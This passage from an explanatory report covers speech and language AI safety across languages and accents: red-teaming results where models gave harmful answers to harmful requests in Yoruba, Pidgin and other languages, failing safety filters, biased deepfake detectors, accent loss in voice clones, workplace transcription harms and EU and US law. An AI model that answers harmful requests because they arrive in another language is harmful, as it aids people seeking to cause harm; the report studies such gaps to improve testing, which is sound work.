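Savoldi and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 study by Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, which used synthetic voices and reported strong accent effects. That study examined deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, which are a harder test than ordinary requests, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The synthetic voices may also have contributed to the difference, although OpenAI's 2024 test also used them and found no accent effect. For ordinary requests, the evidence for a safety gap between languages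 is therefore considerably stronger than for one between accents.

### Languages with less data

RedVox covers five European languages for which training data is plentiful. In languages with less data, the measured rate of harmful answers could be higher, because a model may have learned fewer refusals, or lower, because it may understand too little of the language to help anyone do harm.

Both happened in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models 400 openly harmful written requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers rated about 120 answers per model in each language for harm and for whether the model had understood the request. The table gives the results in percent.

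| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 6 | 92 | 12 | 98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 | 41 | 72 | 23 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 11 | 8 | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13 | 1 | 8 | 28 | 87 |
| Aya 101 | 60 | 25 | 28 | 48 | 52 |

Qwen3 had the lowest rate of harmful answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8 percent of the requests. It understood 87 percent of the requests in Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, and gave harmful answers in Pidgin about twice as often as in English. GPT-4o mini understood enough Yoruba to give harmful answers, and it refused only 1 percent of the Yoruba requests, compared with 47 percent of the English ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood Yoruba well and still gave few harmful answers, so better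 understanding doesn't have to make a model less safe.

The figures for understanding are rough. The raters judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English requests, which is hard to believe. It refused nearly half of them, so the raters may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11 percent of the Yoruba requests but understood only 8 percent, so it must have given some harmful answers to requests it hadn't understood. It sometimes just repeated the request word for word, which might explain this. Dividing the harmful rate by the share understood would be misleading for such a model.

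All six models are old by late 2026, and newer ones do better. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ten African languages, including Hausa, Yoruba, Swahili and Amharic. A language model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, each with two harmless and two harmful requests. Three native speakers labelled every request, and reviewers corrected the machine translations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the answers out of 100 for how well they handled risk and for language quality.

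| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score was only about two points lower in the African languages than in English. The judge is a model from the same company, which may have raised Luna's absolute scores but would not obviously shrink the gap between languages. But the scores are averages over ten languages, so the score for one of them could be much lower.

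Older figures make the safety gap between English and other languages look larger than it now is for the best models. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1 percent of requests in English and 32 percent in Hausa. They also claim that GPT-5 produces ethnic slurs in Javanese, but their source is the same 2024 study, which predates GPT-5.

For smaller models, the European results seem to understate the problem. In RedVox, Gemma 4 E4B, the small version that Savoldi and colleagues tested, gave unsafe answers about 2 percent of the time in English and at most about 8 percent in the other languages. In AfriGuard, its safety score fell from 82 to 46. The two scales aren't equivalent, and AfriGuard used only text, but the decline in AfriGuard is clearly much more serious.

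Many of the low scores reflect what Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance", where the model fails to help with a harmful request only because its answer is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. This resembles being safe by accident, except that a model can understand a Hausa request and still be unable to write a coherent reply, so checking whether it understood would miss the failure.

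Separate safety filters, which many companies run alongside a model, often did badly too. Azime and colleagues tested filters on requests in African languages, and nearly half scored 53 or less out of 100 at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some, including Meta's Llama Guard, mostly missed harmful requests. Others mostly flagged harmless ones, which would block people with legitimate questions.

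### Speech tests in Asian and African languages

The developers' own speech safety tests cover Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tests safety and fairness in English and Chinese with synthetic voices. Savoldi and colleagues note that, unlike RedVox, it mostly tests whether a model responds properly when the right answer depends on who is speaking or how they sound.

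In *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026), open-source models prompted about local stereotypes gave more biased answers in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English) than in English. Answers in Hinglish were no less biased than those in the other Indian languages, even though Hinglish has many English words. The paper argues that voice assistants inherit these biases from the language models behind them. That is likely for an assistant that passes a transcript to a language model, but transcription errors could add to the bias or hide it, so the assistant would need its own test.

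African speech benchmarks mostly measure something other than safety. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tests how accurately models transcribe unscripted African speech in ten fields, including health and finance. *Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tests whether audio models draw the right conclusions from recordings and whether their answers stay stable across accents. A model could do well on both and still help with a dangerous request. There seems to be no published test of how voice assistants respond to harmful requests in spoken Hausa or Yoruba.

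The text results can't fill that gap, because a voice assistant has to understand the speech before its safety training can help. The best freely available recognizers still get about a third of the words wrong in a typical African language. Spoken requests also weakened refusals in RedVox, even in languages that the models handle well. Voice assistants therefore probably serve Hausa speakers worse than text chatbots do. It is uncertain whether they also give more harmful answers, because misunderstanding requests could make such answers less common.

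### The case for Hausa and the case for English first

Tens of millions of people in Nigeria and neighbouring countries speak Hausa, and AI systems are already in use there. Advocates argue that current safety work excludes these people. They say that if developers test only in English and officials write AI rules without Hausa speakers, failures specific to Hausa will go unnoticed until they hurt someone. Terms such as "prompt" and "deepfake" have no settled Hausa equivalent, which makes it hard even to warn people about the risks. Advocates therefore see including Hausa as part of doing safety work properly, not as a favour to its speakers.

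Some safety tests for text models now exist in Hausa. AfriGuard's test set has 996 Hausa requests, which Hausa speakers checked. But this testing is recent and limited. In 2024 OpenAI worked with outside researchers on written tests in Hausa and four other African languages, but these measured reading and reasoning, not refusals. There still seem to be no safety tests in Hausa for speech models.

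Translating English tests isn't enough. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which people in South-East Asia use as an insult for Asians who have supposedly adopted Western values. An English-speaking tester might never think to include it. When Azime and colleagues asked models to sort harmful requests into ten categories, even the best scored below 60 out of 100, including on the English translations. The difficulty may therefore lie partly in the local context and partly in categories that overlap. Native speakers need to decide what counts as harmful, whichever language the test is in.

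There is still a reasonable case for testing in English first. In RedVox, the models that did worst in English also did worst in the other languages, so a cheap English test can rule out the most dangerous models early. GPT-5.6 Luna's small gap suggests that refusals learned in English largely carry over to other languages in the best models. English also has more test material, more trained raters and more reliable automated judges. Nobody can test a new model in every language before release, since Africa alone has over 2,000.

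The next step could be to add languages in stages. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety benchmarks, based on the amount of text available, how well current models perform, the number of speakers and whether a country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. African languages make up less than 0.5 percent of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English, so for many of them researchers would first have to gather basic material.

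Ranking languages by readiness is a practical way to choose where a benchmark can succeed soonest, but it doesn't measure risk. Languages that models handle badly count as less ready, although their speakers may most need a test. The ranking also relies on text data, while many people who would use a voice assistant seldom write their language.

An English safety test becomes a problem when developers treat it as sufficient. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe answers about 5 percent of the time in English and 19 percent in Spanish, even though Spanish is one of the best-resourced languages. A sensible rule would be to screen models in English, then test spoken requests in each language before advertising a voice product in it. A company that already offers its assistant in Hausa can't reasonably say that it is too early to test the assistant's safety in that language.

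## Cloned voices: reproducing accents and detecting fakes

Even if a voice assistant refuses every harmful request, other people can still imitate its users. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used commercial services to clone 40 people's voices from about 20 seconds of audio each. A fraudster could use such a clone to get past a bank's voice check or pose as a relative on the phone. Detectors of synthetic speech are meant to stop this, but they also flag some real speech as fake.

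### How a detector works

A detector learns the differences between recorded and generated speech from many examples of each. In a typical design, a front end (a large model already trained on ordinary speech) turns the audio into numbers, and a smaller back end turns those numbers into a score. The product then flags any audio that scores above a threshold.

A false alarm is a real recording that the detector flags as fake, and a miss is a fake that it accepts as real. Raising the threshold for flagging a recording reduces false alarms but increases misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the miss rate. Researchers usually compare detectors by EER because it doesn't depend on the threshold a company chooses.

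For the same reason, the EER can hide unequal treatment. Suppose scores range from 0 to 100 and are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that recordings in language B, both real and fake, score 8 points higher than those in language A, perhaps because B has sounds that were rare in the training data.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, real recordings | 30 | 38 |
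| Average score, fakes | 70 | 78 |
| False alarms with a threshold of 50 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| Misses with a threshold of 50 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| EER | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Out of 10,000 genuine callers in each language, the detector would wrongly flag about 230 speakers of A and 1,150 of B. The EERs are identical because each is calculated at that language's own threshold, 50 for A and 58 for B.

Deepfake detectors that use the same threshold for everyone can have different false alarm rates for women and men. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila, 2026) tested five detectors this way, and one wrongly flagged 35.7 percent of women's real recordings and 27.1 percent of men's. *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), by the same researchers, tried separate thresholds for women and men. This cut the gap in false alarm rates from 7.8 to 3.6 percentage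 points in one detector and from 5.4 to 1.4 in another.

They report that the change did not reduce accuracy, but they measured accuracy by EER, which a new threshold can't affect. Raising the threshold for one group does let through more fakes of that group's voices. A call centre could still set thresholds by language, since it usually knows which language a caller is speaking. Setting them by accent would be harder, because the software would first have to identify the accent.

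### Differences between languages

In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for measuring such gaps. It has over 237,000 recordings, based on European Parliament speeches by 50 people, with five women and five men for each of five languages. Four voice generators produced the fakes. The five detectors had all been trained on ASVspoof, a series of public detection challenges that use English speech. The table shows their EERs in percent.

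| Detector | ASVspoof edition | Czech | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 2019 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| MHFA | 2019 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| AASIST | 5 | 13.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| MHFA | 5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| SLS | 5 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.8 |

German had the highest or second-highest EER for every detector. English had the lowest EER for only one detector, even though the detectors were trained on English fakes.

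Every detector's scores for fakes differed significantly between languages, while its scores for real recordings didn't. But SCDF has 47,200 fakes per language, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant, and only 250 real recordings per language, from ten people, so a serious difference could go unnoticed. The dataset is therefore much better evidence about which fakes detectors miss than about which speakers they wrongly flag.

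Sex mattered less than age. Four of the five detectors had lower EERs for women than for men, by at most 3.7 percentage points. Four of the five detectors had their highest EER for speakers aged 70 and over. The EER for SLS rose from 12.3 percent for people under 40 to 20.3 percent for the oldest group.

The choice of voice generator affected detection most. The version of AASIST trained on ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 29.4 percent on fakes from F5-TTS and 5.4 percent on those from OpenVoice. That gap of 24 points compares with 7.5 points between its best and worst languages. Staněk and colleagues had to train F5-TTS further before it could produce Czech and Spanish speech, so some of the differences between languages may reflect how well the generators produce them.

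### A fairness index and what it can hide

El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFense*, compared detectors on 23 languages and summarized the differences with an index called GARBE (Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability). It builds on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n groups with error rates xᵢ and an average error rate x̄, the coefficient is

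G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄).

GARBE is a weighted average of this coefficient for the two kinds of error. A score of 0 means every group has the same error rates. Because the formula divides by the average error rate, the same gap between groups gives a lower coefficient when errors are more common. Error rates of 2 and 6 percent give a coefficient of 0.5, while 20 and 24 percent give 0.09.

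Five of the detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019 and five on CodecFake, a newer English collection. The gap between the best and worst languages was 25 to 31 percentage points for the CodecFake group and no more than 12 for the ASVspoof group. CodecFake looks fairer on the language index, which was 0.15 to 0.22 for its group and 0.19 to 0.28 for the ASVspoof group. The gap in points is probably the better guide for a buyer, because a high average error rate doesn't make it look smaller, as it does with the index.

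Training on CodecFake also gave the lowest average equal error rate (EER) across 13 test sets, 22.3 percent compared with 28.2 percent for ASVspoof 2019. A company that chose its training data by that average would have had the wider gaps between languages.

One detector trained on ASVspoof data showed the "low-accuracy parity" that Ginjala and colleagues found in transcription. It performed about equally badly for women and men, with equal error rates of 58.4 and 57.8 percent, both worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

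With CodecFake training, German was again among the hardest languages, with EERs of 29 to 36 percent, while Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were easy. In transcription, by contrast, languages with plenty of data do best. A likely explanation is that generators produce better German than Maltese, leaving fewer flaws to detect. If so, Maltese speakers have some protection from undetected clones only because the clones are poor, and they will lose it as generators improve. Generator quality can't explain everything, because the EER for Irish was about 6 percent with two of the front ends and 43 percent with another.

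### Languages missing from the training data

El Kheir and colleagues also tested detectors trained on HABLA, a collection of Latin American Spanish. These detectors had an average EER of 24.6 percent on English and multilingual tests, which was better than the average for detectors trained on most English sets across all 13 tests. Some signs of fakery evidently carry over between languages.

Training a detector on the right language doesn't guarantee success either. Detectors trained on a Chinese collection, ADD23, did no better than chance on Chinese tests, while those trained on CodecFake had an EER of 28.4 percent. El Kheir and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch in how the fakes were made. But the ADD23 detectors also did badly on ADD23's own test set, so the data or the training may have been faulty.

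*AUDDT* (2025) suggests that what a detector learns may transfer between closely related languages but not to unrelated ones. This is plausible, but the ADD23 result shows that an effect of the generation method can easily be mistaken for an effect of language.

Recent detectors can be far more accurate than the ones in these fairness studies. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a company's report on its own detector, gives an EER of 0.23 percent over 13 languages. The detector wrongly flagged 0.42 percent of real recordings, including 275 in English and 205 in Chinese. These counts don't show which language's speakers are most likely to be wrongly flagged, because they aren't rates. The test lists contained no Hindi.

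### Accents of English

The evidence on accents is thin. *AUDDT* reports 96 percent accuracy on "accented English", but the recordings came from HABLA, which is in Spanish.

*FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by running six detectors on real Common Voice recordings of people in their twenties with US, Canadian, British, Australian and South Asian accents, using a threshold set on ASVspoof 2019. Four detectors wrongly flagged South Asian speakers as fake more often than US speakers, among both women and men. Of the other two, one flagged everybody and one showed almost no difference between accents.

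The detector with the best ASVspoof score, an equal error rate of 0.23 percent, also had the largest gap. It flagged South Asian women 52 percentage points more often than Canadian women. An excellent benchmark score therefore does not ensure that a detector will treat accents equally.

Yadav and colleagues also conclude that most detectors disadvantage Australians. This holds for women, but three detectors flagged Australian men less often than men with any other accent. The study compared thousands of recordings without adjusting for speaker, so a few prolific volunteers could have influenced the results. The detectors are also old as of late 2026. The South Asian result is consistent enough to justify testing current products, but it can't show how large the gap is now.

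### How well synthetic voices reproduce accents

People who use synthetic voices often have the opposite worry, that the software can't produce their accent at all. *It's not a representation of me* examined the versions of Speechify and ElevenLabs available in 2024 in three stages. First, 250 people rated ready-made voices that the services labelled with the listener's own accent. Another 250 compared real recordings with clones. Finally, 26 people heard clones of their own voices and discussed them in interviews.

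The listeners in the first stage also chose which of five accents they were hearing. The table shows how often their choice matched the service's label.

| Accent label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Each service supplied at most six voices per accent, so a few bad ones could have lowered a score a lot. "African" is a crude label for voices that represented Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. Still, no Australian listener heard ElevenLabs' Australian voices as Australian. Listeners gave ElevenLabs higher quality ratings than Speechify, so a high quality rating doesn't show that the accent is right. This is also a problem for researchers who use synthetic voices as test material.

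The clones were much more consistent, varying little between accents. On average, listeners rated the clones' accuracy in reproducing the original accent at 69 percent for Speechify and 78.5 percent for ElevenLabs. The weakness was mainly in the ready-made voices, which are what most people hear from an assistant.

Several interviewees felt misrepresented. One complained that "there is only one Indian accent that you can choose from", found it unlike their own speech, and said it sometimes felt like mockery. An African participant said of the American and British voices, "maybe they were not meant for us". Eight people thought Speechify's clone had neutralized their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. Some did not mind, and a few could imagine using the more polished clone for a presentation.

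Yang and colleagues found a similar loss in Mandarin. They cloned 20 speakers with heavy regional accents and 20 with standard ones, using ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice, and 67 listeners compared the clones with the original recordings. Clones of the accented speakers sounded less like the originals than clones of the standard speakers did, though the difference wasn't reliable for ElevenLabs. All the clones were easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers.

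This suggests that cloning weakens an accent, making the voice clearer but less like the person. Some of the gain in clarity may come from comparing different kinds of speech, since the accented recordings were of conversations and the cloned speech was generated from transcripts. Five automatic measures of voice similarity showed no difference between the groups after allowing for how much each speaker's voice normally varies, so a developer who relied on them could miss the weakened accent.

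### When a better accent helps an impersonator

A clone that keeps its owner's accent is more useful to people who have lost their voice or want to narrate a video as themselves, but also to fraudsters. Eight of the people interviewed said ElevenLabs' clone was indistinguishable from their own recording. About half of the responses favoured a more robotic clone so that listeners could tell it wasn't human.

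Accurate accents may also make detection harder, because detectors can use inconsistent accents to identify synthetic speech. *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features* (Leite, Valadares and Biscainho, 2026) compared 364 real speakers with 57 ready-made voices from eight providers, including Google, OpenAI and ElevenLabs. The synthetic voices mixed regional pronunciations, such as different ways of saying "r" at the end of a syllable, sometimes within a sentence. A detector that used only measurements of a few such consonants had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.3 percent.

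The same measurements worked much less well on clones, with EERs of 15.1 percent on one collection and 37.3 percent on another. Leite and colleagues explain that a clone can copy its target's choice of pronunciations, which makes its accent more consistent. The collections differ in other ways, so cloning may not account for all of the increase in errors. But their explanation fits the finding that the services' clones reproduced accents better than their ready-made voices did.

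A detector that treats a mixed accent as a sign of a fake voice could also flag real people who have one. For example, someone who grew up in Recife and moved to São Paulo may switch between regional pronunciations. Leite and colleagues drew their real speakers from many regions but didn't test migrants separately.

Companies that improve the accents in their voice generators should test detectors on those accents. The tests should use good clones, because poor ones make a detector look more effective than it is. They should also include real recordings of people with each accent, and report false alarms and misses at the threshold the product will use. Otherwise, a bank could install a detector with a low equal error rate and find that it keeps blocking Indian customers while accepting clones of their voices.

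## Consequences for speakers and legal duties to test

There is far more evidence of errors in speech systems than of how those errors affect people. Most warnings about hospitals, courts and job interviews are predictions. The few reports of actual harm come mainly from the speakers themselves.

### Job interviews and monitoring at work

The most detailed account is in *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, filed with partners on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the tax-software company Intuit. Her deaf accent comes from hearing loss, not from a region or a first language, but it can cause the same kind of transcription errors.

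In her first year, D.K. answered customers' calls, and Intuit's software gave her a low score for how closely she followed a script. According to the ACLU, she learned in a meeting with her manager that the software had transcribed her speech incorrectly and recorded departures from the script that she hadn't made. Her supervisors told her that nothing could be done about the measurement and moved her from phone calls to text chat, even though customers had rated her well. She still earned her bonus. This is one side's account, but few other sources link a transcription error to a change in somebody's job.

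In 2024 D.K. applied for a promotion. Intuit had her record answers to about a dozen questions on HireVue's video platform, whose software can transcribe answers, interpret the text and score it for job skills. Intuit rejected her, and she later received advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The ACLU argues that the software probably transcribed her badly and gave her a lower score as a result.

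HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, disputed the central claim, telling HR Dive that "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also rejects the allegations and says it gives all candidates reasonable accommodations. The complaint has only indirect evidence that software scored the interview. D.K. inferred this from the feedback email's return address and generic wording.

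If HireVue is right, the claim about automated scoring of the interview fails, but a separate claim about captions could still succeed. D.K. says that she asked for human captioning, that Intuit told her to use the platform's subtitles instead, and that the platform had no option to turn them on. HireVue's reply also doesn't cover the earlier call monitoring, which used Intuit's own software.

HireVue has disclosed some error rates by accent, which is unusual. Information Age's *AI in hiring risks harm at unprecedented speed and scale* describes research by Natalie Sheard of Melbourne Law School, who found that HireVue uses another company's transcriber and reports a word error rate below 10 percent for US speakers. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts the rate for non-native speakers at 12 to 22 percent, with the highest for people from China.

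These figures show unequal transcription, but they don't show whether scores are unequal too. Transcription errors may affect scores less when software looks for a few key ideas than when it rewards polished phrasing. Accurate transcription doesn't guarantee equal scores either, since the University of Washington experiment found lower scores for some accents even when the models transcribed them well. HireVue's chief science officer, Mike Hudy, told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers judge candidates only on job-related skills, not on race or background. Confirming this would require comparing scores across accents.

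### Clinics, courts and public services

Some doctors use "ambient" tools that listen to a consultation and turn it into medical notes, and some US courtrooms use similar software to transcribe proceedings. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Axios that errors could lead to a misdiagnosis or to false information in a criminal case. Axios gives no example of a patient or defendant harmed by such an error. This is only weak evidence that such harm is rare, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment is unlikely to trace it to a misheard word.

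The evidence from India is also about potential harm. The Voice of India benchmark showed high error rates in several Indian languages. *Global AI Speech Recognition Models Fail Indian Languages, Impacting Critical Services*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, then warned of miscommunication in welfare and healthcare. The entry classes the problem as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because nobody had reported any harm.

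The Ada Lovelace Institute, a UK research body, interviewed 39 British social workers from 17 local authorities about AI transcription tools, along with senior staff who buy or evaluate the tools, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). Many social workers said the tools saved them time. But the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. It also saw a "great risk" of inaccurate information entering people's care records, Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports. Interviews can't show how often this happens or whether it happens more with some accents.

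Social workers are responsible for checking what the tools write, but many lack training and guidance. Some hospitals use separate human reviewers to check the notes. Human review can prevent a lot of harm and still leave one group with more errors than another. Suppose the software gets 5 percent of one group's words wrong and 15 percent of another's, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the errors in both. The error rates fall to 1 and 3 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2, but the second group's error rate is still three times the first's.

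Reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they find an accent hard to understand. They can't reliably catch a plausible error by reading the text alone. They may notice a garbled drug name but have no reason to question "she has taken her tablets", even if the patient said she hadn't. A useful check therefore needs the recording, or someone who was in the room and reads the note soon afterwards.

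Developers say they are also working to reduce the errors. Axios reported that OpenAI, Amazon and Google have started projects to collect more varied speech and say their systems are improving. Allison Koenecke, who led the 2020 study of racial gaps in transcription, told Axios that collecting data once won't be enough and that developers need to keep testing across accents and dialects.

### What speakers do to be understood

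The best evidence of everyday costs comes from Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*. Between July 2023 and August 2025 their team recruited 494 people at four US sites. They analysed the answers of the 215 who had the right background and had nearly completed the questionnaire:

- **Atlanta:** 86 people, mostly Black, from community centres and a conference of Black engineers.
- **Gulf Coast:** 61 people from Mississippi and Louisiana, including Black Americans and speakers of French Creole.
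- **Miami Beach:** 43 students and staff at a university, mostly with Caribbean or Hispanic backgrounds.
- **Tucson:** 25 people, mostly Native American, from a Yaqui cultural centre and a university centre for Native students.

Participants answered the same questions in a recorded interview or online, except that the Atlanta group had a slightly earlier version. The table shows the percentage at each site who chose each way of coping when a system failed to understand them, and participants could choose more than one.

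| Response | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| Speak louder | not asked | 59 | 84 | 88 |
| Slow down | not asked | 69 | 72 | 76 |
| Enunciate more | not asked | 48 | 84 | 84 |
| Change the wording | not asked | 54 | 60 | 72 |
| Do the task by hand | not asked | 59 | 77 | 80 |
| Stop using the technology | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 |
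| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 16 | 26 | 47 | 28 |
| Ask another person to do it | 10 | 21 | 37 | 36 |

In Atlanta, 58 percent of participants chose a broader option about changing how they speak. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Another said that Siri calls the wrong person because it doesn't recognize many of the Black names in her contacts.

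Many participants blamed themselves even though they knew the system was at fault. A Tucson participant whose first language is Navajo said she felt inferior and thought the technology wasn't made for her, but her first thought was always that she was doing something wrong. An Atlanta participant wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language". Overall, 27 percent said they felt self-conscious about their speech when using the technology.

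The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to voice assistants, so it can't show how many of the 83 percent who repeat themselves do so because of their dialect. The personal accounts are better evidence on this point, since people described changing their accents, not just raising their voices.

Liang and Wassink interpret "stop using the technology" as giving it up completely. But everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly, so many probably meant that they gave up on a task or a product. The sample also excludes anyone who had already stopped using voice technology, so it could understate how many people give it up. The high figure for Tucson is based on 20 of 25 people, and a group of 25 is too small for a firm comparison with the other sites.

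Three-quarters of participants said they would provide voice samples to improve the systems, and 63 percent would pay for a service that understood them better. Some wanted payment for their recordings. Liang and Wassink argue that developers should treat such contributions as work and give the communities a say in how the data is used.

### Why error rates miss these costs

A word error rate treats each recording as a separate test, but a person experiences a series of attempts. If software gets each word wrong with probability e, and errors are independent, the chance that it gets every word of an n-word command right is

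P = (1 − e)ⁿ,

and a person who repeats the command until it works needs 1 / P attempts on average. On the US voice commands that Ginjala and colleagues used, the best model had an error rate of 8.5 percent for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. For an eight-word command, P would be 49 percent for Black speakers and 80 percent for white speakers. The average number of extra attempts would be about 1 and 0.25.

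This calculation overstates the number of failures, because errors tend to cluster in certain recordings and many wrong words don't stop a command from working. But it shows that even with an error rate that sounds low, speakers can often have to repeat themselves.

Some harms to speakers lower the measured error rate. If a speaker slows down and hides an accent, the software may transcribe every word correctly, which counts as a success. If the speakers a product serves worst stop using it, they leave no more recordings, so a company that measures errors among its current users will see its average error rate fall. To detect these harms, a company would have to ask people about them, or record how often users in each group repeat a command and how many stop using the product.

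### What the EU will require

The EU AI Act will require some developers to examine their test data. Article 10 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education and law enforcement. The text in the European Commission's *Article 10* covers training, validation and testing data. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to ensure that the data:

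- are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose;
- have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom customers will use the system;
- reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of its use, as far as the purpose requires.

The provider must also look for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data.

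Article 10 doesn't mention accent or language. Still, a company that sold an interview scorer for use in Ireland would find it hard to call its test data representative if every recording were American. It's less clear whether the data would also need to include Nigerian or Polish speakers living in Ireland, because "sufficiently representative" has no numerical definition.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for hiring, education and similar uses, but an amendment postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements.

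The amendment also makes bias testing easier. Checking whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group may require data on people's ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases, with strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to companies that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI.

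Much speech software may fall outside Article 10, because processing speech doesn't by itself make an ordinary voice assistant high-risk. An exception quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* also covers some systems that only do a preparatory task for an assessment, though it never applies to systems that profile people. A company could argue that its software qualifies because it only transcribes interviews for a recruiter to read. A candidate could answer that a bad transcript can affect the decision as much as a bad score. Regulators or courts will have to decide which systems the exception covers.

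The Act comes closest to requiring results by accent in the European Commission's *Article 13*, under which the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". The provider must give this information to the organizations that use the system but doesn't have to publish it, and the article doesn't define which groups count.

### How US law reaches accent

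US federal law has no general rule that companies must test speech software on different accents, but an employer may be liable if its tools discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race and national origin, among other traits, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. Neither law lists accent, so a worker has to connect it to a trait that one of them covers.

For an immigrant from Vietnam or Nigeria, the obvious legal ground for a claim of accent discrimination is national origin. Courts accept that accent and national origin are closely linked, but they let an employer consider an accent that materially interferes with the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court ruled against a Filipino applicant for a clerk's job because of such interference. Software errors are poor evidence of interference if people understand the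 speaker. According to the ACLU, customers gave D.K. good ratings while Intuit's software was misreading her calls.

D.K.'s complaint relies on race and disability, not national origin. Part of the race claim is that speech recognition works worse for Indigenous speakers of English. A Black American could also bring a race claim if software misheard them because of their dialect. A white American with a strong regional accent would probably have more difficulty, since the accent may not be tied to any protected trait.

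A worker doesn't always have to prove that an employer intended to discriminate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, unless the practice is necessary for the job. According to HR Dive, the employer can be liable even when another company built the tool.

Under a traditional rule of thumb, it is a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. With the scoring penalty of 0.2 standard deviations from the earlier example, the penalized group passes at 84 percent of the other candidates' rate if half of those candidates pass, but at about 74 percent if only a fifth do. The same software could therefore meet the rule at one employer and fail it at a more selective one, so a single test by the vendor wouldn't show whether the software meets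 the rule for all its customers.

Candidates seldom have the data to make such a comparison. The ACLU's complaint relies on independent studies of other speech recognizers and doesn't include HireVue scores for different groups. D.K. asked Intuit for her personnel file and, according to the complaint, had received only minimal documents when it was filed.

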